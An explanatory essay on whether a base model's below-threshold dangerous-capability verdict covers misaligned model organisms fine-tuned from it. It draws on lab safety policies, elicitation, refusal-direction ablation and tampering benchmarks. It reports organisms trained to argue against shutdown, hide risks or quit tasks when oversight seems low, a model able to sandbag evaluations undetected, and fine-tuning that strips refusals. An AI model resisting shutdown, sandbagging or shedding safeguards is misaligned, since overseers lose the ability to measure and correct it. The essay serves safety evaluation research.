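# Does a base model's below-threshold verdict cover the misaligned models fine-tuned from it?

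## What a below-threshold verdict says and what derived weights are

A below-threshold verdict is a finding that an AI model lacks a particular dangerous ability, or has too little of it to matter. An evaluator, often the company that built the model, sets a threshold for the ability in advance, tests the model, and reports that it fell short. The finding helps the company decide whether to release the model and how heavily to guard it. Some safety researchers train existing models further to make them deceive people or resist shutdown, so that they can study such behavior under controlled conditions. The starting model's below-threshold verdict is commonly cited as assurance that the resulting models cannot be dangerous. Whether that assurance is sound depends on what the tests of the starting model established and how much the further training can change.

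### Weights, fine-tuning and derivatives

A language model consists largely of weights, which *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on release policy, defines as the "fundamental numerical parameters that define a model's behaviour". A model usually has billions of weights, and training sets their values. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) calls a model open-weight when its developer lets anyone download them.

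Fine-tuning is a further, usually much shorter round of training on a narrower set of examples. It starts from the weights that earlier training produced and adjusts them. In full fine-tuning, every weight can change. *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (2026) reports that this takes hundreds of hours of processor time and, for models above 100 billion weights, terabytes of memory.

The standard cheaper alternative to full fine-tuning is low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. It freezes the original weights, trains two small matrices alongside each large one, and adds their product to the large one. For a weight matrix with m rows and n columns, full fine-tuning can adjust all mn numbers. LoRA trains one matrix of size m by r and another of size r by n, where r is small, so it adjusts only mr + rn numbers, as *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (2024) sets out. If m and n are both 4,096 and r is 16,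 LoRA adjusts 131,072 numbers instead of 16.8 million, or about 0.8 percent. The original *LoRA* (2021) paper reported a 10,000-fold reduction in trained weights on GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights. Hobbyists can now tune a 7-billion-weight model on one consumer graphics card.

LoRA can alter every entry in the original matrix even when it trains only one percent as many numbers, because the product of its two small matrices is as large as the original. However, the change can run in only r independent directions. The practical effect of this restriction varies. The original LoRA paper found the method as good as full fine-tuning, or better, on four models. *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025), a survey, reports tests in programming and mathematics where LoRA fell well short of full fine-tuning on the skill being trained but did less damage to other skills. *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants*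 (2026) also reports that LoRA keeps a model closer to what it learned in pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. A LoRA fine-tune is therefore some reason to expect a modest change in ability, but it does not set an upper limit on that change.

A fine-tune's base model is the model it starts from, whether or not that model has already been trained as an assistant. (Machine-learning researchers often use the term only for models that have not yet had that training.) The weights that fine-tuning produces are derived weights, and the resulting model is a derivative.

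A misaligned model organism is a derivative made for studying misalignment, which means, roughly, that a model acts against its developers' intentions. The term comes from biology, where researchers study fruit flies and mice as stand-ins for other species. It spread through *Model Organisms of Misalignment*, a proposal that Evan Hubinger and three colleagues at Anthropic published in 2023. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) describes five such organisms, all LoRA fine-tunes of Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model. One argues against shutting down AI systems, another leaves out a risk that the user has mentioned, and a third stops a quarter to three-fifths of the way through a list of tasks. The fourth endorses bad arguments, and the fifth recommends short-term temptations. Each misbehaves only when its instructions suggest that oversight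 is low, and each has a control model trained on the same user requests with well-behaved answers.

### Capability, propensity and thresholds

All five of those traits are propensities, meaning things a model tends to do, whereas a capability is something it is able to do. The line between the two is hard to draw exactly, as Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* acknowledges. The paper instead uses a practical definition, in which a capability evaluation gives an upper bound on how badly a model could score on some measure of risk in a given deployment. The rough distinction is enough here. For example, a model that has acquired the habit of never finishing its task list isn't obviously better at chemistry or at breaking into computers as a result.

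*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan et al., 2025), Google DeepMind's account of its safety strategy, describes a capability threshold as a level at which access to the model would significantly increase someone's ability to cause severe harm, compared with the tools they already have. A model that reaches the threshold needs stronger safeguards. It would be unethical to test whether an amateur can build a weapon with a chatbot's help, so evaluators use proxy tasks, such as written questions on the relevant science, and choose a score on those tasks to represent the threshold.

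A low score is informative only if the testers tried hard to get a high one. This effort is called elicitation, and it can involve better prompts, added tools, more computing time per question, or fine-tuning. The EU's AI Code of Practice lists fine-tuning as an example, in a passage reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025). Shah and colleagues say testers should put in as much effort as a motivated bad actor would, but concede that some further improvement is always possible and that how much elicitation is enough remains an open question.

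### The inference, and a way to make it precise

The argument is that testers found the base model below the threshold and the organism is a light fine-tune of it, so the organism is below the threshold too.

*Model Organisms of Misalignment* makes an early version of this argument in reply to the objection that the research could itself cause harm. The best models in 2023 still failed a test of autonomous replication, roughly the ability to spread and keep running without human help. The researchers would only fine-tune existing models, and they did not expect this to make the models much more capable. That expectation is the key premise, and the reply gives no measurements to support it. The reply also relies on keeping the model organisms private. Anyone who repeats the argument for another model has to show that it also fails such a test.

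The expectation has a respectable theory behind it. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes earlier work by Jain and colleagues (2023), who held that fine-tuning rarely alters a model's underlying capabilities and usually adds a thin "wrapper" over them. If so, a misaligned model fine-tuned from the base model should have much the same underlying capabilities. But the passage adds that further fine-tuning can quickly revive a capability hidden under the wrapper. The base model has usually been fine-tuned too, including to refuse dangerous requests, so its low score may reflect that training rather than a lack of capability. The theory therefore supports the inference for abilities that testers have measured, but undermines it for abilities that the base model has but did not show.

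The loose words in the argument are "light" and "below the threshold". Both become clearer with a little notation. Let T be the threshold, expressed as a score on a test of some dangerous task. Let V(B) be the highest score that any fine-tune of the base model costing at most B can reach:

V(B) = the maximum score over all derivatives whose training cost is B or less.

The base model's verdict covers a derivative if V(B) is below T and the derivative's own training falls within the budget B. B is the limit of the assessed envelope, which is the range of modifications, effort and time for which someone has tested or argued that the verdict holds.

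V(B) never falls as B grows, because a larger budget allows everything a smaller one does. At a budget of zero, it is the score of the base model itself. With an unlimited budget, the verdict is uninformative, since someone could completely overwrite the weights and train a different model in their place. The claim "this model is below the threshold" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies a budget.

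The condition is also demanding, because V(B) is the score of the most dangerous derivative that the budget allows, and an organism trained to flatter its users is very unlikely to be that derivative. If V(B) is above T, the organism may still be harmless, but its makers cannot use the base model's verdict to show that.

Budgets of this sort have precedents. SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed, would have extended its rules to "covered model derivatives", models fine-tuned within a set amount of computation. Wei, Stroebl and colleagues discuss the bill in *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (2025). They measured how far an adversary could improve an AI agent on hacking puzzles within eight hours on one high-end processor. The agent's success rate on puzzles from a high-school competition rose by more than 40 percent relative to the starting point.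 This shows that a small budget can raise a score substantially, but the gain doesn't measure V(B) alone, because the adversary could also retry tasks or rework the software around the model. Solving high-school puzzles is also far below a dangerous threshold.

Wei and colleagues barred their simulated adversary from using outside knowledge or a stronger model, on the ground that such help obscures how much of the risk comes from the model under test. That is reasonable for their purpose, but a budget measured only in computation fails to account for this help. Training on a few hundred examples written by a specialist takes very little computation, though the examples may have been expensive to produce. The budget B has to include data and expertise as well as processor time. Otherwise, a derivative can fall within the budget even though it was made with resources beyond anything the testers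 tried.

If the makers of an organism use part of the budget B and then pass the weights to someone who trains them further, the total both use must stay within B.

### Why the estimate is a lower bound

Testers cannot observe V(B) directly, so they try some of the enormous number of possible fine-tunes and report the best score they find, E. Apart from luck in the scoring, E cannot be higher than V(B), because V(B) is the maximum over a set that includes every fine-tune they tried. E can easily be lower, so finding an ability proves that it is there, but failing to find it does not prove that it is absent.

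*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) reports that in early tests on one benchmark, GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5 percent of a certain class of software vulnerabilities. With better supporting software and the same weights, it exploited 71 percent in a single attempt and 100 percent over several. As *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) puts it, a claim that a model cannot do something is "only as good as the effort spent asking". *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) argues that when testers can only send queries and read answers, no finite number of queries yields a guarantee without further assumptions. It recommends fine-tuning as an additional way to look for dormant abilities. Fine-tuning improves the search, but E remains a lower bound.

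Redwood Research appears to disagree, since it defines elicitation as a procedure that sets an *upper* bound on performance. The conflict is smaller than it looks, because that bound is relative to an opponent's skill and labor. If a hundred full-time specialists fail to get a dangerous score out of a model, a lone amateur will probably fail too. This helps the makers of model organisms, who are not trying to raise dangerous abilities at all, because a developer's deliberate search for those abilities should find more than they would by accident. The comparison weakens once the weights are public because, as Redwood Research concedes, no test team can stand in for the whole machine-learning research community.

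Barnett and Thiergart raise the concern that a misaligned model acting on its own might use abilities that no human tester found, whereas for misuse only the abilities that people can draw out matter. This concern is more serious the more capable the base model is, and it seems remote for an 8-billion-weight model that skips the end of its task list.

Since E may be lower than V(B), a careful evaluator wants E to be below T by some margin, called headroom. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, argue for more conservative triggers when a developer releases the weights, because the developer then loses the controls that might have caught misuse later. Evaluators still have to use judgment to decide how much headroom is enough. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists rigorously estimating worst-case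 behavior under realistic tampering as an unsolved problem.

### An invented example

Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a developer sets T at 60 on a 100-point test and scores three versions of one model. The first is the ordinary assistant, which refuses many of the questions. The second is a helpful-only version, trained to comply with requests and never trained to refuse harmful ones. The third has had capability-specific fine-tuning, which is training on the dangerous task or on close stand-ins for it.

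| Version tested | Score | Distance below T |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing assistant | 10 | 50 |
| Helpful-only | 42 | 18 |
| Domain-tuned | 51 | 9 |

A developer who tested only the first version would report a seemingly conclusive gap of 50 points, but most of it comes from refusals. The best estimate of V(B) is 51, which leaves a real gap of 9 points.

Now suppose the search missed the best fine-tune within the budget. If that fine-tune would have scored 5 points more than the best one the testers found, V(B) is 56 and the verdict is still true, with 4 points to spare. If it would have scored 12 points more, V(B) is 63 and the verdict is false, even though every score in the table is accurate. The verdict is true for any error smaller than 9 points, so readers need to know whether the testers could plausibly have missed by that much.

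An organism built on this model might score 10, 42 or something else. A score of 42 would not mean that it had learned anything dangerous, because it could reach that score just by no longer refusing.

A derivative can outscore its base in three ways. Fine-tuning can remove refusals, so that the model answers questions it could always have answered. It can bring out latent capability, an ability that the weights already support but that ordinary prompting does not show. Or it can add a new ability. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024) separates the last two, treating a model that can solve a task but does not when prompted as a different problem from a very large fine-tuning run that teaches something new.

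In the example, the rise from 10 to 42 comes mainly from the loss of refusals. The rise from 42 to 51 could come from latent ability, new ability or both, and we can't tell which from the scores alone. The difference matters a lot for an organism. If the nine points came from knowledge in the training data, a fine-tune without that data will not gain them. If the ability was already latent in the weights, a quite different fine-tune might bring it out by accident.

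## How AI companies count fine-tuning when they assess a model

A developer can find out how far further training would raise a score only by doing some of that training during its own tests. Each company's policy determines how much the testers must do. Anthropic has a Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI has a Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind has a Frontier Safety Framework. In them, the companies set their capability thresholds and describe what they will do when a model reaches one. The policy in force at the time of a below-threshold verdict is the first place to look for what the assessment covered.

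### Anthropic's 2025 policy

When version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) took effect on May 14, 2025, all of the company's models were under ASL-2, the baseline safeguards in its system of AI Safety Levels. To keep a model there, testers had to show that it was far enough below several thresholds. One of these was the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

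Anthropic first ran a preliminary assessment to check whether a model was "notably more capable" than the last one to get a full assessment. A model qualified if it improved on automated tests in risky fields by as much as a fourfold increase in training computation would normally produce, counting improvements in algorithms as well as raw computation. It also qualified if six months' worth of "finetuning and other capability elicitation methods" had accumulated. A model that met neither condition needed no further testing unless the Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member in charge of the policy, ordered a full assessment.

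Anthropic measures the six months in calendar time because, it says, it did not yet have a metric for the effect of these improvements. The rule therefore accounts for general progress in technique, including better prompts and better software around the model, but not for what any particular fine-tune has done. Suppose a researcher at the company had trained a misaligned organism from a model two months after that model's full assessment. Unless the organism did far better on the automated tests, or the officer required a full assessment, it would not have needed one for another four months. Until then, the base model's verdict would have covered it by default. That default is reasonable for a model trained to flatter its users, but it rests on the expectation that small fine-tunes add little capability, and the policy contains no measurements to support this.

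In the full assessment, testers had to show that the model was unlikely to reach a threshold "absent surprising advances in widely accessible post-training enhancements". For elicitation, they had to assume that outsiders might steal the weights or jailbreak the model (trick it into ignoring its safety training), so they had to *perform* tests on versions without harmlessness training. They also had to *perform*, at minimum, "basic finetuning for instruction following, tool use, minimizing refusal rates". But they only had to *consider* how much a realistic attacker could gain from fine-tuning, expert prompting and scaffolding, which is software that lets a model use tools and work through long tasks.

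In the invented example with a threshold of 60, testers who meet this minimum would measure the helpful-only model's score of 42 instead of the refusing assistant's 10, and practice with tools might add a little. They wouldn't have to measure the version trained on the dangerous task, which scores 51. A conscientious tester might do so because of the clause on realistic attackers, since a thief with the weights could certainly train them on the task. But a tester can also consider that gain by estimating it, without training anything.

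Anthropic tried to cover the remainder with headroom. A footnote defines "widely accessible" techniques as those open to a moderately resourced group without large amounts of custom infrastructure or confidential information. The headroom allows for the possibility that someone modifies the model through one of Anthropic's own fine-tuning products, or steals it in the months after testing, and turns it into a model that reaches a threshold. This comes close to V(B), the score of the most dangerous derivative within a budget, where the budget is what a moderately resourced group can do in some months. So Anthropic claimed that its 2025 verdicts covered derivatives, including hostile ones. But it concedes in the same footnote that estimating these effects is "very difficult given the state of research today", and the policy gives no figure for the headroom.

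The company used a cruder and more convincing safety margin for its two thresholds on automated AI research. It could rule out both by showing that a model could not yet do a wide range of software tasks that take a person two to eight hours. A model that fails such tasks would need a very large boost from fine-tuning to replace a researcher. This reasoning also covers models fine-tuned from it, but only as long as models keep failing the easier test.

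The policy also rightly put the burden of proof on the testers. If they could not make the case that a model was below the threshold, Anthropic would treat it as having crossed the threshold, and the company expected that this might happen with models that were not demonstrably close to it. In principle, weak elicitation should therefore have prevented a favorable verdict, but the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decided whether the case was strong enough.

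To pass the tests for ASL-3, the next level up, a company team has to show that realistic attackers are highly unlikely to get dangerous help from the deployed system. In another footnote, Anthropic concedes that this may be difficult or impossible if it releases the weights or lets untrusted users fine-tune without moderation, because fine-tuning probably makes safeguards easy to bypass or remove. Whoever makes a derivative may remove the safeguards, on purpose or by accident, so an assurance that depends on them has almost no chance of carrying over to the derivative, whereas an assurance that the model cannot do something has some chance.

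### The 2026 rewrite

According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's earlier methodology had testers use 1 percent of compute for elicitation and leave a sixfold buffer below the threshold. In October 2024 the company replaced both figures with general requirements to match the effort expected of adversaries and to estimate informally what further progress would add. It reasoned that specific methods go out of date and that the science of evaluation was too immature to determine how large the buffer should be.

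The old figure would have been useful here. Suppose a model trains on 10 trillion tokens (the word fragments that language models read), and the makers of an organism then train it on 10 million more. Each token takes roughly the same computation, so the fine-tune uses about a millionth of the original computation. One percent of the original would be 10,000 times as much. A typical organism therefore uses far less computation than even a modest elicitation budget allows. But whether the testers' training would have revealed the same abilities still depends on what they trained the model to do, which a percentage doesn't measure.

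Anthropic completely rewrote the policy in February 2026, and version 3.4 took effect on July 8. The policy no longer includes the minimum of basic fine-tuning, the requirement to test without harmlessness training, or the six-month trigger. Instead, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, in which it presents its capability and alignment evaluations, describes its safeguards and argues for a conclusion about the remaining risk. It promises to "put significant effort into investigating" the case for risk. It says that AI is moving too fast to specify in advance which evaluations will determine whether a model has passed a threshold.

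A tester could satisfy the old rule, which demanded "basic finetuning", with a poor fine-tune, while a good Risk Report might describe a much more thorough search. But readers can no longer tell from the policy what Anthropic tested before reaching a verdict. They have to read the particular report, and the company may redact parts of it. Outside reviewers would help, since their job includes judging whether the evidence is adequate. The policy requires outside review only when a heavily redacted report covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automated AI research, or when the Long-Term Benefit Trust, one of the company's oversight bodies, asks for it.

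Modified models still appear in version 3.4, in a table of industry-wide recommendations that Anthropic does not commit to following on its own. If a model could replace scarce experts in developing new biological or chemical weapons, its developer should argue that even well-resourced attackers would be unlikely to cause a catastrophe, including with "stolen or modified model weights". For models that could automate the work of large research teams, the argument should also cover unauthorized modification by the developer's own staff.

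One recommendation for that last group of models applies almost word for word to misaligned organisms. The developer should argue that its models have not been "deliberately or inadvertently trained with dangerous goals", or that they are unlikely to cause a catastrophe on their own for some other reason. The developer of an organism trained to have dangerous goals can't make the first argument, so it must show that the organism lacks the ability to cause a catastrophe or that it can contain the organism. An ordinary model's good behavior can make up for some uncertainty about its abilities, but the developer can't rely on good behavior from such an organism.

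Anthropic's Risk Reports may not cover a model organism. Besides publicly deployed models, they have to include models deployed inside the company only if those models could pose risks from misalignment or automated research that significantly exceed those in an earlier report. Because this condition is based on risk rather than ability, a misaligned derivative could in principle meet it even if its abilities were unchanged. But a model that a few researchers query in an experiment is probably not "deployed" in the intended sense.

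### OpenAI's presumption about fine-tunes

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (version 2, April 2025) sets two thresholds, High and Critical, in each of three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model that reaches High needs strong safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical also needs them during development.

OpenAI designs its evaluations to approximate the full capability that the adversary in its threat model could extract. Testers use the most capable settings, the best available scaffolding, and a version of the model that almost never refuses on safety grounds, which may require training a separate variant. They then adjust their effort to the access outsiders will have, for example by fine-tuning the model "if the weights will be released". OpenAI fine-tuned gpt-oss, its 2025 open-weight release, to look for worst cases. For models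 that customers can reach only through OpenAI's servers, the framework does not list fine-tuning on the dangerous task.

OpenAI regards any one-time elicitation as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling" on what may emerge in real use and misuse. This matches the earlier point that E, the best score that testers find, can fall short of V(B). The company says that it takes this uncertainty into account and will reassess as techniques improve, but it doesn't say how much it discounts a result.

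A page later comes a footnote that is the inference of this whole subject, written down as company policy. Models that OpenAI distills, fine-tunes or quantizes from a model below the High threshold "will ordinarily not require additional safety measures", unless there is reason to believe that capability has increased significantly. (To distill a model is to train another one to imitate it, and to quantize it is to store its weights less precisely.)

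The footnote covers only models that OpenAI itself makes and doesn't address those that customers or thieves might produce. It applies only to derivatives of models below High, so it doesn't cover a fine-tune of a model between High and Critical. It is also a presumption, so evidence can overturn it.

The presumption is weak when nobody tests the fine-tune, because a rise in dangerous ability will then come to light only if it also shows up in ordinary use or on general benchmarks. If the base model's score was a lower bound, a fine-tune can score higher without having learned anything new. In the invented example, a closed model could pass at 42, a later fine-tune could score 51, and nobody would have had a reason to check. The presumption is safe when the base model is far below the threshold and becomes less safe as the gap closes.

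OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), written to satisfy Californian and European law, repeats the statement about lower bounds and adds that the company applies "appropriate safety margins", again without a figure. As an example, it mentions treating models as over a threshold when OpenAI could not rule that out. OpenAI did this with Astra, a model it had not yet released, on August 7, 2026, when it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber abilities. Under one of OpenAI's two definitions of that level, a model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. By September 3, when OpenAI published the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), it had concluded that Astra met the threshold.

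Because Astra has no favorable cyber verdict, the footnote's presumption does not apply to models derived from it. Anyone who fine-tunes a model like this to be misaligned needs a different argument that the result is safe. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI promised to revise the Preparedness Framework, but the changes it described concern monitoring, alignment and security rather than elicitation.

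### The adversary as a yardstick

Shah and colleagues describe Google DeepMind's standard as the effort a motivated bad actor would make, but they leave open how much elicitation is enough. All three companies measure effort against an imagined adversary. That makes sense for misuse, but it is an awkward fit for people who make model organisms. They don't want to raise dangerous abilities, but they can change the weights, which a customer of a closed model usually can't do freely.

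The result depends on which attacker the testers assumed. Anthropic assumed in its 2025 policy that an attacker might steal the weights and so have at least as much access as a researcher. For a closed model, OpenAI's testers can assume that the attacker has no access to the weights. Their verdict may be sound for customers but not cover the kind of fine-tuning that produces a misaligned model.

### What the companies report doing

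Companies publish less about how they test models in practice than about how they intend to. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, a 2025 position paper, examined leading companies' safety disclosures and found that the companies rarely evaluated models both before and after adding safety measures, that their methods were not standardized, and that their results were often too vague to inform policy. Without a score from before the safety measures, a reader may have only the refusing assistant's score of 10 points.

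Steven Adler, who used to work at OpenAI, argues in *AI companies should be safety-testing the most capable versions of their models* that companies should test versions specially trained on a dangerous ability, such as designing new biological weapons, and that companies which don't do this underestimate the risk. According to Adler, only OpenAI had committed to such tests, and its public reports did not make clear whether it was carrying them out. The commitment Adler describes is broader than the wording of OpenAI's April 2025 framework, where fine-tuning appears as an example for released weights.

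Daniel, a commenter on the post, recalls warning colleagues in 2022 that dangerous-capability testing would be worse than useless unless fine-tuning eventually became an important part of it. He writes that everyone agreed and settled for weaker methods in the meantime. Another commenter objects that the most capable version of a model doesn't exist yet when the company releases it, because outsiders keep building better scaffolding. That is true, and it is a reason to leave a safety margin. But a reply in the same thread points out that companies sometimes already have specialized versions in-house and don't seem to test those either. If so, the cost of training is a poor reason for not testing them, because the companies have already trained them.

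These criticisms rely on what companies publish, and a company may do more than it reports. They also predate the current models. Still, anyone citing a verdict shouldn't assume that the model was fine-tuned on the dangerous task unless the system card describes it.

System cards can also mislead readers about what a test measured. In the Astra card, OpenAI reports running its tests of harmful requests "without system-level safeguards", meaning that it switched off protections around the model, such as separate programs that screen conversations. The model still had its training to refuse, and the tests measured how safely it responded. A helpful-only test removes that training to measure ability. A near-perfect score on OpenAI's tests therefore gives no information about what a derivative could do once it stopped refusing.

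The same card reports that Astra could sandbag, or strategically underperform on evaluations, without being detected when testers told it to. This complicates any test based on prompting. Astra was following instructions, so the result isn't evidence that it holds back of its own accord. But an organism trained to deceive might, so testing it directly could give a falsely low score. OpenAI anticipated this problem in its framework and proposed either elicitation that overcomes sandbagging or a conservative upper bound on the model's true performance.

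### The case for cheaper tests

OpenAI argues that it needs faster evaluations because advances in reasoning let it improve models more often and with less training than before. It runs automated tests on every covered model, with warning scores set in advance. From time to time, it uses slower studies, such as laboratory trials or expert attempts to misuse the model, to check that the automated tests are reliable. If a model stays below the warning scores, OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group can clear it without a slower study.

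When Anthropic required full assessments every three months, it found that teams were testing less thoroughly in order to test that often, so it changed the interval to six months. Fine-tuning would add more work. A company that releases ten versions a year and tracks three dangerous fields would have to train thirty specialized models a year and guard each one, because a model trained to be good at weapons work is itself dangerous.

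The argument for cheap tests is more persuasive the further a model scores below the threshold. If a helpful-only model scores 15 against a threshold of 60, fine-tuning would have to quadruple the score to change the verdict, so a cheap test is probably enough. If it scores 42, a cheap test is not enough. In April 2025 OpenAI wrote that its best models, even without safeguards, were not capable enough to pose severe risks in biology or cybersecurity. Seventeen months later it released a model at the Critical level for cybersecurity. The argument now applies mainly to smaller or older models.

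As a compromise, a company could fine-tune one model in each generation on the dangerous task, measure the gain, and require the generation's other models to score below the threshold by more than that gain. The margin would have to be generous because the gain might differ between models. Outsiders would also need to see the results. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* notes that the framework does not discuss the details of the capability evaluations, so readers cannot judge whether a limited test was good enough.

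### What each verdict claims about derivatives

None of these policies now gives a fine-tuning budget in computation, data or working hours, so readers have to infer from the wording what a verdict covers about derivatives.

| Policy behind the verdict | Fine-tuning expected in the tests | Claim about derivatives |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2025 | Basic tuning for instructions, tools and fewer refusals | Below the threshold even if a moderately resourced group modifies the model in the following months; margin not stated |
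| Anthropic, 2026 | No fixed minimum | Whatever the particular Risk Report argues |
| OpenAI, closed model | A version that almost never refuses; no task training named | OpenAI's own fine-tunes of a below-High model ordinarily need no extra measures |
| OpenAI, weights to be released | Fine-tuning, amount not stated | Covers roughly what the expected adversary could extract by fine-tuning |
| Google DeepMind, as Shah and colleagues describe it | As much effort as a motivated bad actor would make | Covers only what that effort would reveal; how much is enough remains open |

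## What removing refusals changes in a capability test

When a chatbot declines a question on a capability test, the grader counts the refusal as a mistake. A low score can therefore mean that the model doesn't know the answers, or that it knows them and won't give them. The difference may not matter much to someone using the model as it is, but it matters a great deal for a model fine-tuned from it, because even a little fine-tuning can remove the refusals.

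### Willingness times ability

For a test with written answers, let c be the share of questions that the model attempts, and let a be the share of those attempts that are right. The score is

S = c × a.

In the invented example, the refusing assistant scored 10 out of 100 and the helpful-only version scored 42. If the helpful-only version attempts every question, its accuracy is 42 percent. The assistant would score about 10 if it had the same accuracy but attempted only about 24 percent of the questions. It would also score 10 if it attempted every question and got a tenth of them right, or if it attempted a tenth of them and got all of those right. Without refusals, its score in these three cases could be 42, 10 and 100, respectively. The score of 10 alone doesn't rule out any of these cases, so a verdict based on it sets no upper limit on what the model can do once it stops refusing.

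Publishing the refusal rate would help, since dividing S by c gives a. However, a model presumably refuses the most dangerous questions first, and its accuracy on the questions it answers may not predict its accuracy on those it refuses very well. Testing a version that doesn't refuse is more direct.

Removing refusals also requires a very small budget compared with those discussed earlier. In the example, V(B), the best score any derivative within budget B can reach, is 10 when B is zero and at least 42 once B is slightly above zero. A verdict based only on the refusing assistant therefore covers hardly any fine-tuning.

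### The format of the test

How much refusals lower a score depends on how the test asks its questions. Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026) examined this in *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* with two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B. They used the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a set of 3,668 four-option questions on biology, chemistry and computer security that stand in for hazardous knowledge. They asked each question in its original form and then several times without the options. Llama refused about 10 percent of the time when it had to write its own answer, and Qwen just over 1 percent. Both models almost never refused when they were given the options.

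Llama was also about as accurate on multiple-choice versions of questions it usually refused as on versions of questions it never refused. This is good evidence that the refusals were hiding knowledge, because the weights were the same in both tests.

A multiple-choice score from an ordinary assistant therefore mostly measures ability, and removing refusals should barely change it. I would not extend that to every model, since both of these models have only 8 billion weights and others may decline multiple-choice questions more readily.

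Relying only on multiple-choice questions also weakens a verdict, because picking the right option out of four is easier than writing a working answer, and guessing alone earns 25 percent. The tasks closest to real misuse require long written answers or many steps, so a single refusal can turn a near-success into a failure.

### How a model represents refusal

As a language model processes text, it stores its intermediate results as lists of numbers, called activations, often thousands of entries long. A direction is a fixed pattern across such a list, and researchers can measure how strongly it is present at any moment. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, studied 13 open chat models with 1.8 billion to 72 billion weights. In each model, they found one direction that largely governed refusal. Erasing it made the model stop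 refusing harmful requests, and adding it made the model refuse harmless ones.

Removing refusals barely changed general benchmark scores, except that scores fell on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats popular misconceptions.

Removing refusals mostly didn't damage the model's knowledge of chemistry, which suggests that refusal training leaves a model's abilities in place and adds a fairly separate mechanism that stops the model from using them. When Epifantsev and colleagues removed the refusal direction from Llama, its multiple-choice answers on WMDP also stayed essentially the same. The refusal signal was about three times as strong for the written versions of the questions Llama usually refused as for the multiple-choice versions, where it was close to the level for harmless requests. This pattern was weak and noisy in Qwen.

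Later work found that refusal involves more than a single direction. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger and colleagues (2025) found regions of directions that control refusal, with up to five dimensions, in all the models they tested. *Minionese* (2026), a study of AI safety across languages, reports that Zhao and colleagues (2025) found that models represent the harmfulness of a request separately from the decision to refuse it. A model can therefore still represent a request as harmful after it has stopped refusing.

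The first revision makes little difference to capability testing, because refusal still occupies a small part of the model's activity. The second could matter more, because a model that still represents a request as harmful might answer vaguely instead of declining. A tester who counts only explicit refusals would mistake that vague answer for a lack of capability. Zhao and colleagues' result doesn't establish that this happens, but it is a reason to read some of a helpful-only model's wrong answers before trusting its score.

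### Refusals that weaken by accident

People who make misaligned model organisms may weaken refusals without intending to. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* (Qi et al., 2023) reported that fine-tuning can weaken refusals even when the training data is harmless.

In *TAMPERBENCH*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested this on 21 newer open-weight models with up to 8 billion weights. They applied nine kinds of tampering, two of which used harmless training data. They scored each response to a harmful request from 0 to 1, according to whether the model complied and how specific and convincing the response was. For each combination of model and tampering, they tried 40 settings and reported the most harmful result in which the model lost no more than a tenth of its score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning.

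Every model had a worst-case score above 0.74. Smaller trials on models with 32 billion and 70 billion weights gave similar results, so greater size did not protect them. Harmless data had a weaker effect. Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored 0.35 on average after tampering that used harmless data, compared with 0.85 after malicious tampering.

Even 0.35 probably overstates the effect of an ordinary harmless fine-tune, because it comes from the worst of the 40 settings. Someone training a model to flatter its users usually isn't looking for the settings that most damage its refusals. The maker of an organism therefore can't assume that the refusals survived or that they are gone. They can easily check by giving the organism some of the requests its base model refused.

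These scores don't show that tampering made any model more capable, because a response can be specific and convincing but still wrong. This is one reason for the limit on lost MMLU-Pro points. Without the limit, the version of Qwen3-8B that scored as most harmful under one kind of tampering would agree to almost any request but was much worse at carrying it out, with its MMLU-Pro score falling from 59 percent to 18 percent.

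Hossain and colleagues also tested seven training methods meant to make refusals survive tampering, and none withstood the full set of attacks. A developer who has tested only the refusing assistant therefore can't defend the verdict by arguing that the refusals will last.

Failure to follow the answer format can also lower a score, as it did for one specially hardened model. Before any tampering, that model got 18 percent on MMLU-Pro, whereas the ordinary version got about 45 percent. In 22 percent of its responses, it didn't give the letter that the automatic grader needed. When the researchers had another model grade the content of the answers, the score rose to 24 percent. Most of the loss was therefore real, but further training could presumably correct the part caused by formatting.

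### Whether removal "unlocks" knowledge

Removing refusals raises a model's measured score without adding to the knowledge already in its weights. People often say that it unlocks dangerous knowledge, which is fair from the user's side, since the user can now get answers to questions the model used to refuse.

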